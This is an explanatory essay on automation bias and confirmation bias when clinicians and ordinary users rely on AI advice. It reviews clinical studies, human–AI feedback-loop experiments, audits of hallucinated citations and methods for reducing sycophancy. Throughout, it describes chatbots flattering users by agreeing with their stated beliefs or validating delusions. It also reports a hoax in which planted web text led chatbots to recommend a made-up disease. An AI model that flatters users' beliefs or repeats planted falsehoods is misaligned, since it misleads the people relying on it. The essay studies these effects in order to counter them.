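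When the software was wrong, none of the trainees' four decisions was right, compared with four of six (67%) for fully trained clinicians. One more correct decision would have raised the trainees' rate from 0% to 25%. The difference in how the two groups responded to right and wrong suggestions was statistically significant, which makes it worth following up, but there were too few decisions to estimate the size of the effect.

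Confidence also rose with the software, from 1.09 to 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. Leroy and colleagues call this significant in their discussion, although the p-value was 0.058, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Confidence was about the same whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

In one case in that study, the researchers meant to remove the diagnosis from the records but accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that he didn't. Two of the six people who saw the suggestion got the case right, as did three of the six who didn't see it. We can't learn much about the software from so few people, but the case shows that a clinician can overlook or discount decisive evidence even without AI advice.

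### Good advice that clinicians ignore

If the nurses used a much better system, right 95% of the time, but still accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones at the same rates, they would accept 25 wrong ones and reject about 156 right ones out of 1,000. At those rates, rejecting good advice becomes the more common mistake once a system is right more than about 75% of the time. This mistake may often be harmless, since someone who rejects a recommendation can still reach the right decision another way, but a study that reports only how often people follow bad advice won't show it.

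Other clinicians rely more on their own judgment. Choudhury and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists classified images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but relied little on the AI overall. *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic* cites an older report of a clinician who repeatedly ignored a computer's alert about a medication overdose.

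In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians gained little from using a model that outperformed them. Fifty physicians diagnosed complex written cases using their normal resources, and some of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians' own reasoning may have been hard to shift, or that they may not have known how to ask for what the model could provide, but the trial tested neither explanation. GPT-4 is now old, but a better model would not necessarily help more if the obstacle lies in how people use it.

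In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists to look for early signs of cancer in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The endoscopists assessed each video twice, once with AI and once without. The AI was a real system, so its errors were not invented for the study.

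According to the paper, the endoscopists disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases (165 of 1,034 decisions). In 154 of these, the advice failed to correct an error the endoscopist had also made without AI. In the other 11, the endoscopist was right without AI but wrong with it, despite the correct advice.

Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have produced about 16% more correct assessments, but this figure leaves out the 55 cases in which the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. Following the AI every time would have gained 165 correct answers and lost 55, raising accuracy from 74% to 85%. That is still a large improvement, and it is evidence against the assumption that a human check always makes a decision safer.

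### First opinions and advice that agrees or disagrees

Automation bias can occur without a prior belief, as with Ruth's neighbour and his dehydration, but the feedback loop reinforces a belief the person already holds. To connect the two, a study must record what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

Most of the experiments above did not record what clinicians thought before they saw the advice. If a radiologist chose the wrong category after a wrong suggestion, the suggestion may have replaced her own correct impression or confirmed a mistake she was about to make. Gaube and colleagues propose that early advice could also create the belief. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" first may then look for signs of pneumonia, which is a positive test strategy applied to someone else's hypothesis. They note that doctors in ordinary practice usually ask a colleague only after looking at the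 case themselves.

The endoscopy study includes the missing first opinions, the answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice. If we treat each video as a yes-or-no question, the study's published counts show how often people changed their answer when the AI agreed with them and when it didn't.

| Answer without AI | AI advice | Decisions | Changed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, so it agreed | 640 | 2% |
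| Wrong | Wrong, so it agreed | 84 | 6% |
| Wrong | Right, so it disagreed | 240 | 36% |
| Right | Wrong, so it disagreed | 70 | 29% |

The endoscopists disagreed with the AI 310 times and kept their own answer in about two-thirds of those cases. The AI was right in 240 of the 310 disagreements (77%). The endoscopists gave their first answer more weight than it deserved, as people with a confirmation bias would. They were only slightly better at accepting correct advice than at resisting wrong advice.

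That doesn't prove confirmation bias, because the endoscopists couldn't have known that the AI would be right in 77% of disagreements, and someone who distrusts computers in general would also keep their own answer. General distrust should make people discount the AI even when it agrees with them, whereas confirmation bias should make them welcome its agreement. Researchers could separate the two by measuring how much confidence people gain from agreement and lose from disagreement. In interviews with Roser and colleagues, the endoscopists often could give no specific reason for ignoring the AI beyond saying that it "did not feel right".

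Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a wrong first answer when the AI was right (28% of cases versus 38%), but about as likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong (28% and 29%). The study had only four experts, so the difference could reflect one or two stubborn people. Still, it suggests that experience, which seemed to protect readers from wrong advice in the aneurysm study, may also make them harder to correct.

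People's beliefs about patients, as well as their views of a particular image, may affect how they use AI advice. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal article, describes "selective adherence", in which people rely on an algorithm's prediction when it matches a stereotype. This is closer to confirmation bias than to automation bias, because the same person would ignore the system if it contradicted the stereotype.

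Asking clinicians for a judgment before showing them advice may well reduce copying, but it can also make them resist good advice as well as bad. *Clinician performance and prominence* cites work by Teich and colleagues, who found it difficult to get physicians to change plans they had already made. To compare the benefit with the harm, researchers would need to give some clinicians the advice before they commit to a judgment and others the same advice afterwards, using the same cases.

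Roser and colleagues did vary the order. Endoscopists viewed some videos first without AI and then with it, and others in the reverse order. When the second round had no AI support, their confidence fell but their accuracy didn't. However, they had already seen those videos with the AI's markings and may have remembered them. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how AI affects confidence than about whether it is better to make a judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

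In most of these studies, the clinician's opinion could not affect the advice. The trial by Goh and colleagues is an exception, because physicians wrote their own prompts to GPT-4 and could have included their suspicions. The endoscopy system analysed only the video, so the loop gain described earlier was zero, and the system could contradict a mistaken endoscopist. A sycophantic chatbot that was told what the doctor suspected would contradict the doctor less often.

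The table allows a rough estimate of what this would cost. Without AI, the endoscopists were right in 69% of the 1,034 decisions, and with it they were right in 74%. If the AI had always agreed with their first answer, and they had changed their minds as rarely as they did in the rows where it agreed, their accuracy would have stayed at about 69%. Nearly all the benefit came from disagreement. (The estimate assumes that people respond to agreement in the same way whatever its source, which nobody has tested here.)

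### From planted errors to ordinary practice

The next table compares how often people ended up wrong after wrong advice and after right advice. Some percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong decision after wrong advice | Wrong decision after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 55% | 18% |
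| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Gaube and colleagues, other doctors | 25% | 62% | 25% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | 16% |
| Leroy and colleagues | 24% | 60% | 38% |
| Roser and colleagues | 15% | 64% | 19% |

The third column can include errors that clinicians would have made without the AI, so it doesn't measure how often bad advice misled them. In the endoscopy study, endoscopists gave a wrong answer in 64% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but in most of those they had also been wrong without it. The AI turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 20 of 154 cases, or 13%. Studies can't show which errors the AI caused unless they record clinicians' answers before the advice or include an unaided group.

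A real system's errors also tend to occur in different cases from the errors researchers plant. Working alone, the endoscopists were wrong on 55% of the videos that the AI got wrong, compared with 27% of those it got right, probably because some videos were hard for both. Bad advice therefore has fewer correct answers to change, but clinicians are also less able to catch the AI's errors. When researchers plant an error in an easy case, they create a mistake that the real system might never make and that a clinician working alone would have avoided.

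Experiments with planted errors show that advice has a causal effect on people's decisions, because the experimenters chose which advice would be wrong and large differences in decisions followed. They can't show how many patients wrong advice harms, because that also depends on how often the system errs and what happens afterwards. If wrong advice turned a right decision into a wrong one half the time, a system that was wrong 30% of the time would cause 15 wrong decisions in every 100, and one that was wrong 2% of the time would cause one.

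Even that calculation is right only if people follow wrong advice equally often however rare it is. They might follow rare errors more, because a reliable system gives them little reason to check. The students in the NASA experiment had an aid that gave few wrong instructions, and they followed about two-thirds of those. But the nurses saw four right recommendations before the first wrong one, and only 41% accepted it, slightly below their average for wrong advice. An artificially high error rate can therefore exaggerate the number of bad decisions while making people warier than they would be at work.

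Experiments also remove much of the freedom clinicians have in practice. A participant who must accept or reject a recommendation can't order another test or ask the patient a question. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians often accepted some parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others, or waited.

Trials in real clinics give a better idea of the net effect, which is good for some tasks. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard method of two readers. The AI also cut their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a possible sign of missed cases, were no more common in the AI group. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous,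 in 55% of patients with AI and 40% without.

These systems point to a spot the doctor can inspect, which is easier than checking a written diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended reasoning, but nobody has tested that directly. Automation bias may still have occurred in the trials, which show only that it didn't outweigh the benefits they measured.

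High error rates also occur outside experiments. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated the model. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to notice.

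Using even a helpful AI system may make clinicians worse at working without it. In a study that Sánchez also reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their centres began using it routinely. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each period lasted only three months, and the patients may have differed between them, so the AI may not have caused the fall. If it did, doctors could become less able to catch the software's mistakes the longer they use it.

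## Publishing the result: how AI output reaches later users and models

Ruth's forum post about cheese could reach other people, or Ruth herself, through a search engine or a later chatbot, and seem to come from an independent source. This loop is much slower than the one within a single conversation, and most of the people involved never meet.

Researchers have mostly studied its links separately, and the evidence for them is uneven.

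| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A belief shapes text that a person writes with AI | Documented in short experiments, such as the one-sided essays people wrote after using an agreeing chatbot |
| The person publishes the text, errors included | Documented for invented references |
| Later searches return it | Documented in a few traced cases |
| Later models learn it in training | Documented for a small image classifier, inferred for chatbots |
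| Later users come to believe it | Documented in experiments, inferred for text that began with another user's belief |

### From people's answers to a network and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) covers more of this chain than any other laboratory study. Its experiments involved 1,401 people in total. In the main one, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

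The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, then tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad. Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. When using the network, they answered, saw its answer and could change their own. They called 49.9% of the arrays more sad when working alone and 56.3% when using the network, including 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

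These percentages count only first answers, which people gave before they saw the network's answer for that array. So they had picked up the network's bias and were applying it to new faces rather than copying its answers.

People changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the network disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. In a separate experiment, people who saw nobody else's answer changed their own about 4% of the time. There were only two options, so agreement couldn't make anyone's answer more extreme, but it seems to have prevented more than nine in ten of the changes people would otherwise have made, some of which would have been corrections. A chatbot that agrees with Ruth might similarly lead her to stop researching before she reconsiders.

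### Why noisy answers made the network more biased

A network trained to match people's answers does best by giving the more common answer for each array. Suppose 53 out of 100 people call an ambiguous array sad. The network will match the most people if it calls every such array sad, which turns a lean of 3 percentage points from an even split into one of 50. A small lean makes no difference on a clear array, where nearly everyone agrees.

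Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on labels with different amounts of noise.

| Labels used in training | Share of labels that were right | Lean towards "sad" in the labels | Lean of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels, 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
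| Random labels, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The same reasoning should apply to any system that gives its best guess on questions where its training data are divided. It applies less to a chatbot that picks answers in proportion to their probability, because that would reproduce a 53–47 split without widening it.

The network trained on participants' answers was right about 66% of the time, slightly more often than the participants. Its users therefore had some reason to learn from it, even though it was more biased than they were.

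### What the human-only and mislabelled groups add

To test whether people would pass on the bias in the same way, the researchers replaced the network with 50 people who had studied the first group's answers. These people called 54.8% of new arrays more sad, not significantly different from the first group's 53%. Two further groups saw mislabeled answers. One believed the network's answers came from a person, and the other believed people's answers came from an AI.

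| Real source | What participants were told | Changed answer after disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11.3% | 0.9 points, not significant |

How often people gave in to advice depended mostly on how its source was labeled. Gaube and colleagues found no such effect when doctors read chest X-rays, but their human adviser was an experienced radiologist, while the one in this study was another participant.

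Glickman and Sharot conclude that both the source of the answers and their label made people more biased. But the AI's answers leaned 15 points towards "sad" and the human ones only 5, so the AI's answers were three times as biased. Dividing each group's rise in bias by the lean of the answers it saw gives 0.42 and 0.52 for the groups that believed they were using AI, and 0.25 and 0.18 for the other two. On this rough calculation, people who thought the answers came from AI picked up no more bias per point of lean from real AI answers than from human ones.

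### How far the experiment closes the loop

The network multiplied the first group's lean by about 5, and its users took on about 0.42 of the network's lean. Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of about 2.1, far above the 0.045 to 0.14 estimated earlier for a turn of web search. But the "feedback loop" in the paper's title is a chain from people to a network to other people. Nobody trained a second network on the final group's answers, so extrapolating from this gain would be a mistake.

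However, people's own bias shrank with practice. The first group called 57% of arrays more sad in its first block but only 52% later, and the final group lost a similar early bias before it interacted with the network. A network trained only on practised people's judgements would have had less bias to amplify.

The task was also very different from research with a chatbot. People judged faces they saw for half a second and had no theory to defend. The AI was an image classifier that gave one-word answers without reasons. Glickman and Sharot say that further work is needed to establish how long the bias lasts.

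Their second experiment shows that the same kind of learning can help people. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right, and saw the estimates of three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and the third made errors as large as the second's but in no consistent direction. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased one raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while the third had no significant effect on it. In follow-up studies, people who used just one algorithm for longer kept becoming more accurate with the accurate one and more biased with the biased one.

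This supports the distinction between hallucination and sycophancy, since errors in different directions can cancel out over many answers. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had equal influence.

The third experiment most resembles publication, because people only looked at AI output they had not asked for. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, depicted white men in 85% of its pictures of "a financial manager". After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. But participants made their choices right after seeing the pictures, and some may have guessed what the experiment was about.

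### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn the reinforced beliefs, in a loop that continues until the whole population settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real chatbot users.

In the model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. People keep taking noisy measurements of it. The AI learns from their stated beliefs, giving each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight λ₂. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Each full turn multiplies the recycled evidence by

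g = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂,

which is a loop gain. Qiu and colleagues prove that people's beliefs converge on the truth if g is at most 1, and never do if it is above 1.

The sum used earlier for Ruth's bad evening helps explain why. At g = 0.9, old evidence is eventually counted ten times, which makes people overconfident but leaves their average estimate sound, because nearly all the evidence gets the same extra weight. At g = 1.1, evidence that has been recirculated 50 times counts nearly 1,300 times as much as a new measurement, so any errors in the earliest measurements stay in the belief permanently.

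With 100 people, g exceeds 1 when both weights are above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. They add that very large groups don't automatically lock in, because people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight.

The result is also weaker than "lock-in to a false belief" suggests. The group never reaches the exact truth, but it can end up very close. Under the model's equations, 100 people with a gain of 1.1 would typically settle on a value that is off by only about 2% of the error in one person's measurement, because dozens of early rounds still count. A mistake that everyone shared at the start would leave the group much further from the truth, but the model assumes that people's errors are independent.

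For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people moved towards a single view on each of four topics, always near one end of the scale. Some convergence is unsurprising, because the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and they received no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more surprising, though it may be a quirk of the model.

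The real data come from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If each new version of GPT had learned from users and reinforced their views, variety should have fallen over time, and the trend should have turned downward when a new version arrived.

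Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three version changes with usable data, although one of these results depended on how the researchers measured variety. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. They say that fact-checking, and abilities that models don't learn from people, could work against lock-in, and they suggest that AI companies run randomised trials. Another limitation is that the measure tracks which concepts people write about, not what they believe about them. If users all started arguing about abortion, from both sides, variety would fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

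### Invented references in published papers

Scientific papers are a good place to look for AI errors in real use, because a reader can check whether a cited source exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers held on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some real references can't be matched because they are badly formatted or cite obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before chatbots. They estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

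Most papers with invented references contain only a few. Peer review doesn't reliably remove these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues found the same rise. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the audit identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of 2.47 million biomedical papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. It was 57% higher in review articles, which clinical guidelines often rely on. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

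The two audits disagree widely about the rate, though. Zhao and colleagues put it at 0.27% of references in PubMed Central in August 2025, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, given that papers in their sample had about 51 references each. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the same archive at the end of that year, less than a twenty-fifth as many. It counted references individually flagged as fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess without judging each reference.

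Zhao and colleagues think their figure is probably a lower bound. But *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, could verify only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented, which shows how few may survive a strict check. There is good evidence of a rise since 2024, but not of how large it is.

Its cause is also partly an inference. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, and Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The *Lancet* team doesn't rule out other contributors, such as paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that neither audit proves that a language model produced any particular reference.

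The audits also don't show what the authors believed beforehand. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that the errors arise when an author asserts something as fact and asks AI for a citation. That would be the first step of the loop, and it resembles what happened with some court filings, but Topaz's audit didn't measure it. The bigger risk for Ruth's kind of question may be a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues think this is more common than invented titles, and no reliable method yet exists for detecting it on a large scale.

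### Phantom papers in search results

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists some papers only because other papers cite them, so a nonexistent paper can get an entry. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased since 2024. Their own method would miss a nonexistent paper that has been cited often enough, because it accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title.

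Ben Williamson, who writes about education, found citations to an article he had never written and traced the false reference. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarises his account of how a growing number of papers treat the article as a real source. Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the nonexistent article had 43 citations in Google Scholar, but stresses that ghost references existed before language models.

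People copy citations without opening the cited papers. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same incorrect reference to a real paper in 16 papers at major AI conferences, and traced a case in which later papers had copied a mistake from an earlier one.

The 43 citations could also have arisen without authors copying one another. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study which found that invented references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Different people who ask a chatbot for a source on the same subject could therefore get the same phantom reference independently. The earlier citations would then have played no part in the later ones, so there would be no loop. To find out whether the reference was copied or generated independently, researchers would have to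 trace where each author got it.

A hoax is clearer evidence that published text can change what chatbots tell people. Researchers made up an eye complaint called bixonimania and put information about it online. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several popular chatbots would then suggest it to people who described sore, itchy eyes after looking at a screen. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* adds that the information was obviously false.

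*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the hoax preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. The case shows that a claim can spread from a few documents into chatbots' answers and into another paper, whether or not through a chatbot. It can't show a belief reinforcing itself, because the hoax text was invented on purpose.

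### From published text to the next model

Chatbots that search the web can pick up a false claim soon after someone publishes it. Training is a slower route, and there is much less evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues write that future models will learn today's hallucinations, because developers often train on the same open collections of papers, but they didn't test this on any model. A phantom reference that appears only once among the billions of sentences in a training set may have little effect, but repetition across dozens of papers could increase it.

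Developers also deliberately train new models on AI output, including many of the instruction-tuning examples that Yang and colleagues studied. But developers choose those examples, so this practice isn't evidence that a belief a user publishes reaches a later model's training data.

A developer could test the last step directly by training two copies of a small model on the same text, but including papers that cite a nonexistent source in only one copy's training data. If only that copy then cited the source when asked for references, the papers would be the cause. Varying the number of these papers would show how many it takes for the model to repeat the false citation.

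## Running an inquiry that can show the user to be wrong

Ruth can't influence what a developer puts into the next model, but she can choose how to do her research before she posts about it. A seven-step procedure addresses most of the biases described so far. Some steps are supported by evidence from chatbots and others by older research or plain reasoning, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

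1. Write down the belief, how probable it seems, and what would lower that probability. (Borrowed from older research on computer advice.)
2. Ask about the subject without revealing the belief. (Tested on chatbots, though only for its effect on their answers.)
3. Ask the opposite question in a fresh session. (Borrowed from experiments without chatbots. Tests on models show that the wording changes the answer, but not that the user benefits.)
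4. Request representative evidence, not support. (Reasoned. The closest test with chatbot users is the number puzzle.)
5. Open the sources and group those with a common origin. (Reasoned from studies of citation errors.)
6. Revise the probability. (Reasoned from Bayes' rule.)
7. Record what the searches looked for and didn't find. (Borrowed from systematic reviews, whose authors document their searches, but untested here.)

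### Committing first and considering the opposite

The first step gives Ruth something to compare her later confidence with. It also requires her to name a result that would count against her belief, which most of Wason's students never looked for.

The nearest evidence comes from research on cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in 2021 with 199 people on a task about cutting carbohydrates from meals. People had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for the recommendation, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the system simply showed them a recommendation and an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this error. The benefit was larger for people who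 enjoy effortful thinking.

Committing to an answer can also backfire. The endoscopists described earlier mostly kept their first answers when an AI that was usually right disagreed with them. Writing "60%" may be safer for Ruth than writing "it's the cheese", because she can lower a number without admitting that she was wrong, though this is a guess.

The third step has a longer history. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people read evidence about a social issue and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. In the first, the researchers told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction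 to be fair did.

The technique also works on numerical estimates, which tend to drift towards a figure people have just considered, an effect called anchoring. *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) found that the drift was smaller when people first gave reasons why the figure was inappropriate.

In these experiments, people did the thinking themselves. If Ruth asks a chatbot for the case against blaming cheese, she only has to read it, and she may read it with the same bias she brings to any unwelcome text. Before she asks, she could write down two reasons why cheese might not be to blame, which would be closer to what people did in the older research. The one-question reminder that Leung and Urminsky gave people after a caffeine search was similar, and it removed about half the effect of a slanted search.

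Asking the opposite question at least brings back different material. In *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, Kim and Torr (2025) gave models the same factual questions in several wordings. For example, they asked what evidence supports the view that small doses of the flavouring MSG are harmful, and also what evidence challenges it. The accuracy of the answers changed with the wording. Asking for evidence against a claim should tend to help when the claim is false, and asking for evidence in its favour should tend to help when it is true. Ruth can't choose the better wording in advance without already knowing whether the claim is true.

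Kim and Torr propose running several versions of one model, each adjusted by a different amount towards or away from the stance in the prompt, and combining their answers. They report that this reduced the bias. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, so it is a tool for developers. Ruth can only ask her question both ways and look at the sources. She should use a new chat with memory switched off each time, because her earlier messages or a stored profile could reveal her view.

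### Keeping the view out of the question

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested the second step on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, including plain claims, beliefs ("I believe that…") and convictions ("I am convinced that…"). Two language models scored every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

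Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored higher, and replies to convictions scored highest. Dubois and colleagues report a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and statements. If that means 24% of the scale, or 3.6 points, it is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

They then tried to reduce sycophancy in replies to the statements. The percentages below, calculated from the coefficients in their statistical model, show how much each method cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given point on the scale.

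| Method | Cut in odds |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to respond "without being sycophantic" | 46% |
| Tell the model to restate the message as a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Have a separate model write the question and pass on only that | 81% |

The last method probably works best because the model that answers is never given the user's opinion. Ruth can do the same by not typing her opinion. Putting her theory in the third person is a poor substitute, since changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut the odds by only about 21%.

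Part of the result comes from the measure itself, because the graders looked for excessive agreement and for avoiding disagreement, and a plain question gives a model much less to agree with. Two of the three models tested also did the grading. None of the questions had a clear right answer, so the trial can't show whether the replies became more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the trial for general readers, advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief, but Ruth's question would still leave out the wine if she phrased it that way.

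A question can also reveal the user's view. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, including which of two names to give a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. Adding "I've settled on Willow" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

Many newer models agreed less often with "Willow is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral version of the question, while several older ones agreed slightly more often. Other leading wordings could still increase agreement in newer models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the question ended in "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had "settled on" a name, although both wordings reveal the same preference.

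Sounding unsure didn't help either. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of the 106 models, by 27 points on average. Some of that gap may not be sycophancy, since a model can truthfully agree that either name might be better. Still, Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy towards confident users and Parikh found more agreement with tentative ones, so Ruth can't rely on any particular tone, and it is simpler for her to leave her view out.

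### Representative evidence and false balance

Ruth should probably ask for more than the strongest evidence against her theory, because in the number puzzle, random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict their guesses. She can't get a random sample of real cases from a chatbot, but she can ask for every controlled trial of cheese and headaches, whatever the result, and for how many found a link.

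Germani and Spitale suggest prompts that ask for arguments on both sides and ask which claims experts dispute. These are better than "explain why X is true", but the answers can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose 19 trials find no link, one finds a link, and the chatbot describes the three best arguments for each side. If each trial supports its own finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the full set favours "no link" by 1.5¹⁸, or nearly 1,500 to 1. A reader who sees three points on each side might reasonably conclude that the question is open. Asking for the number and quality of the trials on each side reduces this risk.

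A chatbot's list of trials may be incomplete or partly invented, so searching a medical database is a better way to count them.

### Instructions to challenge, and training

Germani and Spitale also suggest telling the chatbot one's view and asking for the best counterarguments. This reveals the belief, so it belongs after the neutral search. The conspiracy-theory experiments showed that a chatbot told to argue can change minds, but constant disagreement is no more informative than constant agreement. Ruth would get objections to the cheese theory even if it were right, so she should judge them by their sources.

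In a Georgia Tech simulation reported in October 2026, a single instruction reportedly cut the validation of delusions by 73.8%. *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, 2026) presents the research as a way to restrain chatbots that approve of absurd ideas. The percentage means little without a starting rate, since it could describe a fall from 80% of replies to 21%, or from 8% to 2%.

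Like other results from simulated users, this one covers only the chatbot's side of the feedback loop. *DelusionEval* (2026) makes a related criticism of several earlier tests, which used simulated delusions and no real conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) acknowledges that its scenarios, which came from existing reports, may not cover the full range of delusional thinking.

The design of *Lost in Delusion* (2026) makes such comparisons easier to interpret. Its simulated users express the same distress with and without a delusion, and human annotators check a sample of the automated scores. The study compares a minimal instruction with a standing safety instruction and with prompts that have the model assess the user for delusional beliefs before it replies. A further check would be to include true claims that sound unlikely, because an instruction that makes a model reject those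 too would still score well on a test containing only delusions.

Germani and Spitale propose an AI literacy exercise in which students write a leading prompt and a balanced one on the same question, then compare the answers. It would take a few minutes and show students an effect they might not otherwise believe in, but Germani and Spitale report no trial of it. The trial of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI showed that training doesn't guarantee protection. Warnings worked well in the simulations, but the simulated users could calculate how far to discount a flattering chatbot. The classroom exercise would show students that they should discount a chatbot's answers, but not by how much.

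### Ruth's inquiry as a log

In the following log, every trial, link and percentage is invented.

| Step | What Ruth does | What she writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States her belief before opening the chatbot | Aged cheese triggers my headaches: 60%. More trials without a link than with one would lower this. Each sound trial counts 1.5 to 1. |
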